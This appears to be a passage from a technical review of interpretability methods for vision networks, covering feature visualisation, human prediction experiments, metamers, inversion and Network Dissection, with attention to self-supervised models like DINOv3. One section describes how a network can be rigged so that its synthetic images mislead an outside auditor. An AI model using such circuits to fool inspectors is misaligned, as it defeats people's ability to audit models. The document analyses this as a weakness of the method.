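The large gap fits the idea that individual neurons mix several features. But a single AI rater produced all the scores, and it judged only whether the images shared a clear theme. Nobody tested whether that theme predicts the response to a new photograph. The choice of features may also have contributed to the gap. The mean of 2.90 is identical to GPT-5.4's rating in the main comparison, which used features selected for high activation, so the two sets may be the same. Because the experiment included no label-trained model, the neurons' low score can't be attributed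 to self-supervised training. The score does suggest that studies of DINOv3 may reach quite different conclusions depending on whether they visualise its neurons or a dictionary learned from them.

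## How far synthetic images can be trusted

An unrecognisable synthetic image has two possible explanations. The feature may respond to something that people don't recognise, or the method may have failed to show what the feature responds to. A classifier's output units help to separate these explanations because they stand for known classes. *VITAL* used several methods to synthesise images for the class units of a ResNet-50 trained with ImageNet labels, then ran the images through the same network. The network assigned 21% of the images from the older Fourier method to the intended class, compared with 29% of those from MACO and 99.9% of those from VITAL. The units were the same each time, so the failures came from the methods. A method can fail in this way because an image that raises the score for one class, such as goldfish, may raise another class's score even more.

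A synthetic image can be recognisable without showing what a unit responds to. VITAL's reference images were photographs of the class in question, which makes a recognisable result more likely whatever the unit responds to. Diffusion models have a similar influence, so Zhou and colleagues advise interpreting each image relative to the model that produced it. A better test is whether the images help people predict how a feature will respond to a new photograph.

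### Choosing between two photographs

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, ran this kind of test on GoogLeNet. In each trial, the participant sees nine reference images that activate a channel as strongly as possible and nine that activate it as little as possible. Between them are two new photographs, one from each end of the channel's activation range. The participant picks the one they expect to activate the channel strongly, rates their confidence, and then learns the answer. The reference images are either synthetic, made with the method from *Feature Visualization*, or photographs from ImageNet.

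In the first experiment, ten people chose correctly 82% of the time with synthetic images and 92% of the time with photographs. Without reference images, they scored close to 50%, the rate expected from guessing. Synthetic images therefore gave useful information about a channel, but photographs gave more. Correct answers also came about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. In a second experiment, with 23 people, the gap was wider, with 72% correct for synthetic images and 91% for photographs.

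The second experiment also found no significant difference between people who knew convolutional networks well and people who didn't. Channels hand-picked as especially interpretable gave only slightly higher accuracy than random ones, and that difference wasn't significant either. Published examples may therefore be more representative than critics feared, at least for this network.

Photographs have an advantage in this test because participants also choose between photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that the aim is to explain how units behave on natural images. But high accuracy doesn't show that participants know what causes the activation, which synthetic images should be good at revealing. For example, someone who mistakes the grass channel in the earlier example for a dog detector will still correctly choose a new photograph of a dog on a lawn over one of a bridge.

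The test is also easy by design, since the two photographs come from opposite extremes of a unit's activations. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel used it to compare nine models in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023). Photographs were more helpful than synthetic images in every model tested with both. The researchers repeated the test on two of the models with slightly less extreme photographs, from around the 99th percentile. Accuracy dropped sharply when the references were photographs and fell close to chance when they were synthetic images.

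### Covering part of a photograph

In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) designed a task in which knowing which things tend to appear together helps less. They made two copies of a photograph that strongly activates a GoogLeNet unit and covered a 90-by-90-pixel square in each with a uniform colour. They placed the square where it left the activation highest in one copy and lowest in the other. Participants saw both copies and chose the one they expected to activate the unit more. If the photograph shows a dog on a lawn and the unit responds to grass, the right choice is probably the copy with more grass visible.

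Five groups of 50 crowd workers took the test. One group saw nine synthetic images for the unit, another saw nine photographs, and a third saw a mixture. A fourth saw photographs with everything blurred except the most important patch, and the fifth saw no reference images.

| Task | Synthetic images | Photographs | No references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two photographs, first experiment | 82% | 92% | Close to 50% |
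| Two photographs, second experiment | 72% | 91% | – |
| Two photographs, second experiment, only one reference image | 64% | 73% | – |
| Two copies with a covered square | 67% | 66–67% | 60% |

Accuracy was also 66–67% with the mixed and blurred images. Only the group without references differed significantly from the others. Carelessness is unlikely to explain the low scores, because two of the researchers took the test and scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher.

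People could reach 60% without references because some guesses are more likely to be right than others. Always choosing the copy that leaves the main object visible gives 63%, as does always choosing the copy whose square covers the less varied part of the picture. Synthetic images improved on these rules by about four points. These results don't support the idea that synthetic images are especially good at isolating causes, but they don't favour photographs either.

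One limitation is that a square of fixed size may cover only part of what the unit responds to. Accuracy also varied a lot between units, and was higher when the unit's activation differed more between the two copies. The method used to generate the images matters too, since people did better with MACO images than with the older kind in a similar test by Fel and colleagues.

### Altering a model to change its synthetic images

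In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed, by altering networks, that a unit's synthetic image need not be related to the unit's response to photographs.

Their first method adds a small circuit to GoogLeNet. Suppose that unit $F$ responds to feathers and unit $D$ to doughnuts. A separate classifier $E$ examines the input and outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthetic image, finished or unfinished. With a large constant $k$, the circuit in effect computes

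$$B = \mathrm{ReLU}(D - kE), \qquad C = \mathrm{ReLU}(F - k(1 - E)), \qquad A = \mathrm{ReLU}(B + C)$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. For a photograph, $E = 1$, so $B$ is zero and the new unit $A$ behaves like $F$. During activation maximisation, $E = 0$, so $C$ is zero and $A$ behaves like $D$. If $k = 100$, $D = 3$ and $F = 8$, then $A$ is 8 for a photograph and 3 for a synthetic image. Gradient ascent on $A$ starts from noise, which $E$ classifies as synthetic, and produces a doughnut. Yet in photographs $A$ responds only to feathers.

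The classifier was 99.49% accurate on images it hadn't seen in training. When Geirhos and colleagues changed the synthetic images of all the output units in this way, the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. They could also make the synthetic images show the Mona Lisa. The circuit still worked when they turned off the jitter, scaling and rotation during synthesis, because the classifier still detected the images.

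In their second method, which needs no classifier, they added an extra term to the output of a layer in ResNet-50 and set the term's threshold so high that it stayed at zero for photographs. Synthetic images usually activate units much more strongly than photographs, so they crossed the threshold. The extra term then determined what gradient ascent produced. All 512 units in the layer gave nearly identical synthetic images, while the network's accuracy on ImageNet didn't change.

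Both methods require someone to alter the model, so they matter most when an outside auditor uses synthetic images to inspect a model whose developer has something to hide. They don't show that ordinary models mislead people in this way. But the second method relies on the fact that, in ordinary networks too, synthetic images often activate a unit far more strongly than any photograph does. The unit's behaviour in that range may reveal little about its normal behaviour.

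### How a network processes synthetic images

To look for a similar problem in an unaltered network, Geirhos and colleagues checked whether synthetic images and photographs activate the same units on their way through GoogLeNet. They used ten output classes, with ten synthetic images for each. At every layer, they measured how similar the activations for a synthetic image were to those for photographs of the same class, using a rank correlation. They then put the result on a scale set by photographs alone:

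$$\text{score} = \frac{s_{\text{synthetic}} - s_{\text{different}}}{s_{\text{same}} - s_{\text{different}}}$$

Here $s_{\text{same}}$ is the average similarity between two photographs of the same class, and $s_{\text{different}}$ is the average between photographs of different classes. For example, if two cat photographs have a similarity of 0.5, a cat photograph and an aeroplane photograph 0.3, and a synthetic cat and a cat photograph 0.35, the score is 0.25. A synthetic cat scores 1 if it is as similar to a cat photograph as another cat photograph is, and 0 if it is only as similar as an aeroplane photograph is.

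The scores were close to zero through roughly the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues accept that synthetic images may differ from photographs in low-level features, but they expected more similarity in the layers that respond to parts of objects. To check whether any unusual image would score badly, they also tested two other collections of photographs, one of which contains no ImageNet classes. Through most of the network, photographs of the same class in these collections were still much more similar to each other than synthetic images were to ImageNet photographs.

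Geirhos and colleagues conclude that synthetic images don't explain how networks process natural ones. That may be too strong, because their score compares all the activations in a layer, including many that have no effect on the target unit. A synthetic image that showed only what activates the unit, with no background, would differ from photographs in many of these other activations and could score badly as a result. The opposite error is also possible, as Geirhos and colleagues point out. If a unit responds to grass and its synthetic image shows a realistic cow on grass, the image will score well even though the cow is irrelevant. A low score is therefore a reason for suspicion, but it doesn't identify what is wrong.

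### What a maximum reveals about a function

The third argument is mathematical. A unit is a function $f$ that turns an image $x$ into an activation. At best, activation maximisation finds the image with the highest activation, and minimisation finds the one with the lowest. Geirhos and colleagues asked how well someone who knows both images and their activations, $f_{\max}$ and $f_{\min}$, can predict $f(x)$ for other images.

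A trivial strategy is to guess halfway between $f_{\min}$ and $f_{\max}$ every time, which is never wrong by more than half the range. They proved that no strategy can guarantee anything better for neural networks in general. Whatever prediction $p(x)$ someone makes from the two images, there is a function $f'$ with the same two images and the same two activations for which

$$\max_x |f'(x) - p(x)| \geq \frac{f_{\max} - f_{\min}}{2}$$

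It isn't even possible to guarantee a correct answer about whether a new image's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

Two pixels are enough to show why. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be their brightness, from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and consider two units:

$$f = 0.99\,x_1 + 0.01\,(1 - x_2), \qquad g = 0.01\,x_1 + 0.99\,(1 - x_2)$$

Suppose $f$ and $g$ are two functions of a two-pixel image. Both reach their maximum of 1 when the first pixel is white and the second black, and their minimum of 0 when the colours are reversed. Synthesising images to maximise or minimise each function therefore gives the same results for both. But when both pixels are white, $f$ is 0.99 and $g$ is 0.01. The synthetic images don't show that $f$ depends almost entirely on the first pixel and $g$ on the second.

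The two extremes are more informative under stronger assumptions about $f$. If $f$ is a linear function of a single pixel, they determine it completely. If there is a strict enough limit on how fast the activation can change as the image changes, we can use them to tell whether a new image's activation is closer to the minimum or the maximum. Neither assumption is realistic for a large vision model without special constraints.

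The theorem is compatible with the 82% accuracy that Borowski and colleagues measured. It concerns what someone can guarantee for every possible function, but training may tend to produce functions that people guess correctly. How often it does so is an open question. Geirhos and colleagues found that people predicted GoogLeNet units somewhat better when the gradient's direction changed less over the first steps of the ascent. This suggests that simpler units are easier to interpret, but a second measure of simplicity showed no such relationship.

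Top-activating photographs aren't fully reliable either, because two functions can share the same few highest-scoring photographs and differ everywhere else. Images at intermediate activations, like those Zhou and colleagues sampled, should narrow down the possibilities, but they can't guarantee a correct interpretation.

### Using synthetic images on self-supervised models

Geirhos and colleagues consider synthetic images useful for exploration but not for confirmation, and advise combining them with photographs and other methods. In the dog-and-lawn example, a synthetic image that showed only blades of grass would be a reason to suspect that the dogs are irrelevant. A researcher could then measure the feature's activation on empty lawns and on dogs indoors. The conclusion would rest on those measurements, so it wouldn't matter much if the synthetic image was unreliable.

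Nearly all the evidence comes from convolutional networks trained with labels. Borowski and colleagues tested only GoogLeNet, as did the occlusion experiment. Geirhos and colleagues tested GoogLeNet and ResNet-50. The comparison of nine models included two that learned from captions but none that learned from images alone. It omitted synthetic images for vision transformers because there was no generally accepted way to make them.

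The mathematical result applies to self-supervised models because it doesn't depend on how a network was trained. The two ways of altering a model probably work on them too, because neither uses class labels. They need only a detectable difference between synthetic images and photographs, or a gap in activation. The processing check is harder to transfer because it relies on output units with known classes. For a DINOv3 feature, a researcher could instead compare the synthetic image with the photographs that activate the feature most, but those photographs may share content unrelated to it.

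The accuracy figures are the least transferable to other models. In their comparison of models, Zimmermann and colleagues note that researchers developed the standard method and its settings mainly on GoogLeNet. If people found synthetic images from DINO less helpful than those from GoogLeNet, unsuitable settings could be the reason. An unrecognisable image of a single DINO feature is even weaker evidence that DINO's features are harder to interpret. Zimmermann and colleagues tried to reduce this bias by adjusting the number of steps and the regularisation for each model, so that the images activated its units to a comparable degree. A study of self-supervised models could do the same.

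## Images that a model treats as the same

Activation maximisation looks for an image that makes one feature respond strongly. Feature inversion starts from a photograph instead. A program records every activation that the photograph produces in a layer, then looks for other images that produce the same activations. If $f(x)$ is the layer's activation vector for image $x$, and $x_0$ is the photograph, the aim is to find

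$$x^* = \arg\min_x \left\| f(x) - f(x_0) \right\|^2$$

The photograph itself reaches the minimum of zero, so only the other solutions are informative. The layer has kept whatever information all the matching images share with the photograph and lost whatever varies among them.

Suppose an image has three pixels, with brightness 0.2, 0.6 and 0.5. One unit in a layer adds the first two pixels and the other copies the third, so the activations are 0.8 and 0.5. The images (0.8, 0, 0.5) and (0.4, 0.4, 0.5) give the same activations. The layer keeps the brightness of the third pixel and the total of the first two, but not how that total divides between them.

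A real layer may have a vast number of matching images, and the method determines which of them a researcher sees. A decoder is a network trained to turn activations back into pixels. If its loss is the squared pixel error, it returns roughly the average of the matching images, which is blurry wherever they differ, as Perera, Merlos and colleagues (2026) explain in *Conditioning Source and Velocity*. A generative model returns one realistic match at a time and fills in any detail that the activations don't determine. Gradient descent from random noise, with no constraint on the image, can return a match that doesn't look like a photograph. Studies that use different methods can therefore seem to disagree about the same layer.

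### Reconstructing a photograph

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2020) used inversion in *What makes instance discrimination good for transfer learning?* to compare contrastive networks with a supervised one. All were ResNet-50s, and the target was the last convolutional stage, a seven-by-seven grid with 2,048 numbers at each position. To avoid noisy results, they used a technique called the deep image prior, which generates the image with an untrained convolutional network $r_\theta$. The program feeds this network a fixed block of noise $z_0$ and adjusts its weights $\theta$ for 3,000 steps:

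$$\min_\theta \left\| f(r_\theta(z_0)) - f(x_0) \right\|$$

An untrained network of this kind has learned nothing about photographs, but its structure makes smooth shapes easier to produce than fine noise.

The reconstructions from MoCo, SimCLR and an earlier contrastive method, InstDisc, covered the whole scene, with objects at the right size and in the right place. Those from the supervised network lost large parts of the image. Zhao and colleagues also used another network to measure the perceptual distance between each reconstruction and its original. Over 1,000 ImageNet photographs, the average distance was 5.59 for MoCo and 6.43 for the supervised network.

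They suggest that the training tasks explain the gap. A contrastive network has to tell each photograph apart from all the others, so almost any detail may help, while a classifier can ignore everything except the parts that distinguish one class from another. Their object-detection experiments support this explanation. After further training on that task, the supervised network more often drew its boxes in the wrong place, which might happen if it had discarded information about an object's full outline.

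The contrastive networks' reconstructions often had the wrong hue, probably in part because training had altered the images' colours so heavily. Some of the information the networks kept may be due more to the architecture than to the training, since a seven-by-seven grid preserves rough positions by design.

### Sampling many images from one embedding

A single reconstruction doesn't show which of its details come from the activations and which from the method. In *High Fidelity Visualization of What Your Self-Supervised Representation Knows About*, Bordes, Balestriero and Vincent (2021) addressed this by generating several images from each embedding. They trained a diffusion model to remove noise from ImageNet photographs, with each photograph's embedding as an extra input. After training, they gave the model a new photograph's embedding and started each image from different random noise.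 If every image shows a dog facing left but the backgrounds differ, the embedding probably records the pose and not the background.

They trained a separate diffusion model for each representation. Most of the comparisons used ResNet-50 backbones. Each of a ResNet-50's 2,048 outputs is an average over the whole image, so the outputs have no grid of positions. The self-supervised methods included DINO, SimCLR, VICReg and Barlow Twins, all of which train a network to give similar outputs for altered copies of a photograph.

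The samples from each backbone closely resembled the original photograph, including the animal's pose and size. Samples from the projectors varied much more. To test specific properties, Bordes and colleagues altered the photograph, for instance by zooming in or removing the colour, and checked whether the samples changed in the same way.

| Property | Self-supervised backbone | Self-supervised projector | Supervised backbone |
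|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the object | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Colour or greyscale | Kept | Mostly lost | Kept |
| Background colours | Kept | Mostly lost | Kept |
| Background content and object style | Kept in detail | Mostly lost | Mostly lost |

Self-supervised training pushes a model to produce outputs that stay the same when colours change. These results suggest that most of this invariance arises in the projector rather than in the backbone. The rotation test on SimCLR described earlier also supports this.

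Barlow Twins was a partial exception. Its projector kept nearly as much information as its backbone, but lost some about colour. This may be partly because the projector is larger, with 8,192 outputs compared with 256 for the DINO projector.

Both the supervised and self-supervised backbones kept the object's size and the background's colours. The finer content of the background and the appearance of the object varied much more in the supervised samples. The comparison therefore supports only the claim that self-supervised backbones keep more of these details.

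Some of that variety may come from the diffusion model. Bordes and colleagues computed each sample's embedding and ranked 50,000 validation photographs by how close their embeddings were to it. The original photograph had an average rank of 1.00 for DINO and 1.16 for SimCLR, but 5.65 for the supervised network. They argue that label training gives photographs of the same class similar embeddings, so a tiny mismatch can change which photograph is nearest. Even so, part of the variety in the supervised samples may come from looser matching to the original's embedding.

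The diffusion model may also add details to every sample, such as grass behind a dog, regardless of what the embedding encodes. Altering the photograph is a better test, because the samples should reflect the change only if the embedding encodes it.

These results seem to conflict with the wrong hues that Zhao and colleagues found. Both could be right if the backbone keeps enough information for a trained diffusion model to recover the colours, but not enough for an untrained network to do so. The studies also differ on position, which Zhao and colleagues' images preserved better. The samples did not reflect vertical shifts of the photograph, probably because the backbone's outputs were averages over all positions.

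Bordes and colleagues also trained a VICReg model with random crops as the only alteration. Samples from its embedding of a guitar had the right colours but the wrong shape. A linear probe on this model was about 95% accurate on the training photographs but only about 20% accurate on new ones. This fits what Chen and colleagues suspected, that a network trained without colour distortion can match crops by colour alone. The alterations used in training therefore affect what a self-supervised model learns as well as what it discards.

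### Metamers and human recognition

Both studies favoured images that look natural. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) deliberately did not. In colour science, metamers are physically different lights that look identical to people. A model metamer is an image that differs from a photograph but produces almost the same activations at some stage of a network. Feather and colleagues started from noise and adjusted the pixels for 24,000 steps to minimise

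$$\frac{\|A - A'\|}{\|A\|}$$

where $A$ holds the photograph's activations and $A'$ the metamer's. They accepted a metamer only if its activations matched the photograph's much better than those of random pairs of images did, and if a classifier gave both the same label.

The researchers then tested whether people could recognise the metamers, which were made from 400 photographs in 16 categories, such as bear, bicycle and oven. Participants saw a photograph or a metamer for 0.3 seconds and chose one of 16 icons, so guessing would be right about 6% of the time. A metamer counted as recognised if participants put it in the right category, even if it looked different from the photograph.

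Four of the networks were self-supervised. SimCLR, MoCo v2 and BYOL used a ResNet-50, while IPCL used a version of the older AlexNet. Feather and colleagues compared each with a supervised network of the same architecture. In both groups, people recognised metamers from early stages well, but their accuracy fell at later stages and approached chance at the last ones. Unrecognisable metamers are therefore not peculiar to self-supervised models. At intermediate stages, some of the self-supervised networks had more recognisable metamers than their supervised counterparts.

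A layer can distinguish photographs in great detail and still respond to some noise as if it were a photograph of a dog. The images that match a photograph can include both realistic images and images that look like noise. Unconstrained descent searches among all images, whereas a diffusion model searches only among realistic ones, where a match may have to resemble the photograph closely. This may explain why reconstructions from the late stages of similar networks are recognisable.

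A metamer reproduces the activations of a whole layer, so each unit in that layer responds to the noisy metamer much as it does to the original photograph. A unit whose synthetic image looks like noise may therefore still respond to photographs in an orderly way, in both supervised and self-supervised networks.

Other networks also mostly failed to recognise late-stage metamers from the supervised and self-supervised ResNet-50s. Across 219 stages of different networks, the more recognisable a stage's metamers were to other networks, the more recognisable they tended to be to people. Feather and colleagues conclude that much of the difficulty in recognising metamers comes from invariances specific to each network. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) supports this, finding that late-stage metamers of single networks were again unrecognisable,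 but images optimised to match several convolutional networks at once could look natural and recognisable.

Training can reduce these invariances. Metamers became more recognisable when Feather and colleagues used networks trained to resist adversarial examples, although metamers from the networks' late stages were still harder to recognise than photographs. Adding a smoothness penalty to the search helped less.

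The images found also depend on the search method. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) searched for images with similar activations without gradients. For standard networks, other networks recognised its late-layer images far more often than they recognised metamers, even though the metamers were closer to the original photographs. Feather and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure may not sample matching images evenly, so their results show that unrecognisable matches exist and are easy to reach by gradient descent, but not how common they are.

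### Reconstructions from recent transformers

In the ResNet-50 studies, the supervised and self-supervised networks shared an architecture. Comparisons of newer models are rarely as well controlled. Perera and colleagues trained a generative decoder for each of five networks on 68,410 ImageNet photographs and tested the decoders on 4,474 others. The table gives the perceptual distance between the reconstructions and the originals, with lower values meaning closer reconstructions. The scale differs from the one Zhao and colleagues used.

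| Network | Trained on | Perceptual distance |
|---|---|---|
| PE-Spatial | Images with text | 0.154 |
| Swin | Class labels | 0.159 |
| ConvNeXt | Class labels | 0.171 |
| DINOv3 | Images alone | 0.193 |
| SigLIP 2 | Images with text, plus self-supervised tasks | 0.197 |

DINOv3's reconstructions were further from the originals than those of both supervised networks, although the ResNet-50 results might suggest the opposite. A self-supervised model therefore won't always give the most faithful reconstructions. But the networks differ in architecture as well as training, so the table doesn't show that self-supervision made the reconstructions less faithful.

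A supervised transformer can also keep much of the information in an image. In *Understanding Transformer-Based Vision Models via Modular Feature Inversion*, Rathjens, Reyhanian and colleagues (2024) trained decoders to reconstruct images from the features of several transformers. Reconstructions from a standard vision transformer used for classification kept fine detail and the original colours even at the end of the encoder. Those from DETR, a model trained to detect objects, became blurrier at later stages and drifted towards typical shapes and colours. Vision transformers may be able to keep so much partly because their layers are large. In ViT-B/16, the 196 patch tokens hold 150,528 numbers, as many as the pixel values in a 224 by 224 colour image, while the averaged output of a ResNet-50 has only 2,048.

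Allakhverdov, Tarasov and colleagues (2025) make a closer comparison in *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis*. They trained decoders for SigLIP and SigLIP 2, which have the same architecture, and measured whether another model gave the original and the reconstruction similar embeddings. SigLIP 2 did better at all four resolutions they tested, whether the embeddings came from CLIP or a larger version of SigLIP 2. They attribute the advantage to SigLIP 2's image-based training tasks, self-distillation and masked prediction. That is plausible, but SigLIP 2 was also trained to write captions and on text in more languages, which may explain part of the advantage.

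They also inverted DINOv2 and several other models, and reported that training on image-based tasks generally gave better reconstructions. But DINOv2 received images 518 pixels wide, compared with 224 for the CLIP models. Reconstructions improved with resolution even within one model family, so the advantage may come partly from the larger input.

A failed reconstruction doesn't necessarily mean that the activations lack information about the image. *Readout Representation* (2025) applied the deep image prior to DINOv2 and CLIP. For CLIP, the method was unstable and often produced an image of one uniform colour. But Allakhverdov and colleagues trained decoders that recovered images from several CLIP models, so CLIP's activations must contain more information than those uniform images suggest.

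### From a whole layer to one feature

However faithful a reconstruction is, it can't show what an individual unit responds to. Suppose we rotate a layer's activation space by multiplying every activation vector by an orthogonal matrix $Q$, which preserves distances. Then

$$\| Q f(x) - Q f(x_0) \| = \| f(x) - f(x_0) \|$$

so exactly the same images match the photograph as before. But each unit is now a mixture of the old ones. A layer with one clear meaning per unit and a layer that scatters every meaning across all its units can therefore give identical reconstructions.

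The extra background detail in self-supervised backbones doesn't show whether their features are harder to interpret, because inversion can't reveal which units record it. A few units might record the background and be easy to name, or every unit might record a little of it along with other things, which would make the units harder to interpret.

Editing the activations before decoding them gives more information. Allakhverdov and colleagues found an orthogonal matrix that, when applied to SigLIP 2's patch tokens, swapped red and blue in the reconstructed image. This shows that the tokens represent colour in an orderly way, but it does not show which units respond to colour, because the matrix acts on all 768 coordinates together. Bordes and colleagues took a photograph of a dog in clothes, found the group of SimCLR units most often active for similar photographs, and set them to zero. The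 samples then showed clothes without a dog.

In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) changed one dictionary feature at a time in DINOv3 and SigLIP 2. If $h$ is a patch token, $z_k$ the feature's activation and $w_k$ its direction, the edited token is

$$h' = h + (\gamma - 1)\,z_k\,w_k$$

Setting $\gamma$ to 0 removes the feature, and setting it to 2 doubles it. The researchers edited only the patches where the feature was most active, passed the tokens through the transformer's last layer, and decoded the result into an image. Comparing an image decoded with the feature weakened to one with it strengthened can separate properties that occur together in photographs. For example, two features may respond to the same striped feathers, one to the presence of stripes and the other to their density.

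To test whether the edited images helped, Gu and colleagues asked GPT-5.6-Terra, a language model that accepts images, which of two new photographs would activate a feature more. Chance accuracy was 50%. For DINOv3 features on a dataset of bird species, accuracy was 66.3% with top-activating photographs alone and 68.2% with the edited images added. Adding photographs with low activation instead raised it to 73.0%, and using all three kinds gave 74.8%. On ImageNet, adding the edited images to the top-activating photographs lowered DINOv3 accuracy from 74.7% to 71.4%. The edited images seem most useful for picking out fine visual differences, but even on the bird dataset, ordinary photographs with low activation helped more.

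## Counting units that match labelled concepts

A researcher can learn what a unit responds to by looking at its top-activating images, but a layer may have thousands of units. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) automated this work. Their program compares each unit with concepts that people have marked in photographs, such as "dog" or "brick", and counts the units that match one. Researchers can use these counts to compare whole networks, including networks trained with labels and networks trained without them.

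### How Network Dissection works

Bau and colleagues merged several labelled datasets into one called Broden. It covers 1,197 concepts: objects, object parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours. Most labels are masks showing which pixels a concept covers. Scene and texture labels apply to the whole image, and a program gives every pixel one of eleven colour names.

To test a unit, the program runs all the images through the network and records the unit's activation at every position. It finds the value that only 0.5% of these activations exceed. It then enlarges each activation map to the size of the image and keeps the pixels above that value, which gives a mask of where the unit fires most strongly. Finally, it compares this mask with the mask for each concept, using a measure called intersection over union (IoU):

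$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

Here $M_k(x)$ is the mask of unit $k$ on image $x$, $L_c(x)$ is the mask of concept $c$, and the bars denote the number of pixels. The sums include only images with at least one label of the same type as the concept, such as an object label.

For example, in a dataset of three photographs with 1,000 pixels each, the unit's mask covers 15 of the 3,000 pixels, or 0.5%.

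| Photograph | Pixels in the unit's mask | Pixels labelled "dog" | Pixels in both | Pixels in either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog on a lawn | 10 | 20 | 8 | 22 |
| Brown sofa | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Dog in the shade | 0 | 13 | 0 | 13 |
| Total | 15 | 33 | 8 | 40 |

The IoU for "dog" is 8/40, or 0.20. The unit loses credit both for firing on the sofa and for missing the second dog.

The program labels each unit with the concept that has the highest IoU, and counts the unit as a concept detector if that IoU is above 0.04. This threshold is low. If a unit's mask and a concept each cover 100 pixels, they need to overlap by only 8 pixels, since 8/192 is about 0.042. A "dog detector" may therefore fire mostly on other things, and a polysemantic unit can easily qualify. Bau and colleagues report that other thresholds change the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks.

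The IoU threshold can also be too high for concepts that cover a large area. If a concept covers more than 12.5% of the pixels, a mask that covers 0.5% of them can't reach an IoU of 0.04, even if it lies entirely inside the concept. (The exact limit depends on which images the sums include.) *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), an extended version of the first paper, reports that a larger mask led the program to assign more units to colours, textures and large regions. Zhou, Bau and colleagues kept the small mask because it reveals more specific responses. For instance, one unit responded most strongly to horses and more weakly to anything brown.

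Human raters also checked the labels. They saw 15 images with a unit's most activating patches highlighted and decided whether a phrase described most of the patches. The test used units that people had already found interpretable in a version of AlexNet, an early convolutional network, trained to classify scenes. For units in the last convolutional layer, raters accepted 71% of the program's labels and 91% of labels written by people. They accepted 75% of the program's object labels but only 39% of its texture labels.

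### The first comparisons with self-supervised networks

Bau and colleagues applied the method to ten self-supervised networks, and to twelve in the extended paper. All but one were versions of AlexNet. The training tasks included the colourisation and jigsaw tasks described earlier, as well as filling in missing regions, putting video frames in order and predicting the sound that accompanies a frame.

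The main measure was the number of unique detectors, or different concepts that at least one unit detects. An AlexNet trained to classify scenes had the most. The self-supervised networks had many texture detectors but relatively few object detectors. Bau and colleagues concluded that training on the self-supervised tasks was much weaker than training on a large labelled dataset at producing interpretable concepts.

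The detectors also differed between tasks. The colourisation network had almost no colour detectors. Its input has no colour, so a unit that helps it predict green would probably match "grass" or "tree" instead. The jigsaw and sound networks developed some detectors for objects and parts. Recognising how parts fit together should help with a jigsaw, and recognising people and cars should help to predict sounds. Bau and colleagues suggest that units learn to represent the concepts the training task requires. On this view, colourisation may need little more than textures.

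Zhou, Bau and colleagues also trained a network to write captions, using photographs with five human-written captions each. Its image-processing part, a ResNet-18 trained from random weights, developed many object detectors. This suggests that learning from language can help object detectors form even without class labels. But the self-supervised networks had a different architecture, so comparing them with the captioning network doesn't isolate the effect of language. Among the supervised networks, a ResNet had more unique detectors than an AlexNet.

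The early self-supervised networks may also have had fewer object detectors because they had learned less about objects in general, rather than because they represented objects in a less interpretable way. They were much less useful for classifying images than the supervised networks, and networks with more object detectors tended to classify better.

Like labels, dropout affects the balance between texture and object detectors. Dropout switches off random units during training. When Zhou, Bau and colleagues trained a scene classifier without it, the network developed more texture detectors and fewer object detectors, although accuracy fell only from 50.0% to 49.2%.

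These networks are now mainly of historical interest. The comparison shows that the training task affects which nameable units emerge, but it provides little evidence about contrastive or self-distillation models, which learn much better features.

### Parts and wholes in a contrastive network

In the thesis *Contrasting contrastive and supervised models interpretability*, Yejin You (2021) applied Network Dissection to a contrastive model and an equivalent supervised one. The contrastive model's units tended to match parts of objects, such as the top half of a dog or the left half of a person, while the supervised model's units tended to match the whole dog or person.

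This gap differs in kind from the one in 2017. A unit for the top half of a dog has a clear meaning, even if it takes more words to describe. The unit may be harder to recognise without a heatmap, since its top-activating images would all show dogs.

The thesis also found that the contrastive model's activations were less sparse, with fewer at or near zero. This can make interpretation harder, because more active units have to be considered when explaining the model's response to a photograph. The few images that activate a unit most also account for less of its total activity. Polysemantic units could produce these dense activations, but so could units for common textures, which would also be active in many photographs.

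### Two ways to count detectors

Later comparisons report the total number of detectors as well as the number of unique ones. The two can rank networks in opposite orders. Consider two layers with ten units each:

| | Units with a label | Total detectors | Unique detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer A | 5 "dog", 2 "grass" | 7 | 2 |
| Layer B | 1 "dog", 1 "grass", 1 "wheel", 1 "sky" | 4 | 4 |

Layer B covers more concepts, but a randomly chosen unit is more likely to have a label in layer A. The total number of labelled units is therefore more relevant to whether a typical unit is hard to interpret, although the method's standard measure is the number of unique detectors.

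Both counts use only each unit's best label. If a unit has an IoU of 0.10 with "grass" and 0.09 with "dog", it counts only as a grass detector. If no other unit detects dogs, "dog" is missing from the unique count.

Dai, Cai and colleagues (2021) used both counts in *UniMoCo* to study the effect of labels. MoCo v2 learns to match two views of the same photograph. UniMoCo also treats two photographs as a match if they have the same class label, so without labels it is the same as MoCo v2. Dai and colleagues used it to train ResNet-50 networks with 0%, 10%, 30%, 60% and 100% of ImageNet's labels, and compared these networks with an ordinary classifier trained with the cross-entropy loss on all the labels.

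MoCo v2 had more detectors in total than the ordinary classifier, although a linear probe on it was less accurate (71.1%, against 76.5% for the classifier). In the UniMoCo series, the total rose steadily with the share of labels. The number of unique detectors showed no clear trend and was highest with 10% of the labels.

Dai and colleagues conclude that labels aren't critical to interpretability. The comparison between MoCo v2 and the classifier supports this, since MoCo v2 scored higher without using labels. But the two networks also differ in their loss and training procedure. The UniMoCo series is a better test of the effect of labels alone, and adding labels raised the total in that series. Most likely, labels help somewhat but the choice of loss can matter more.

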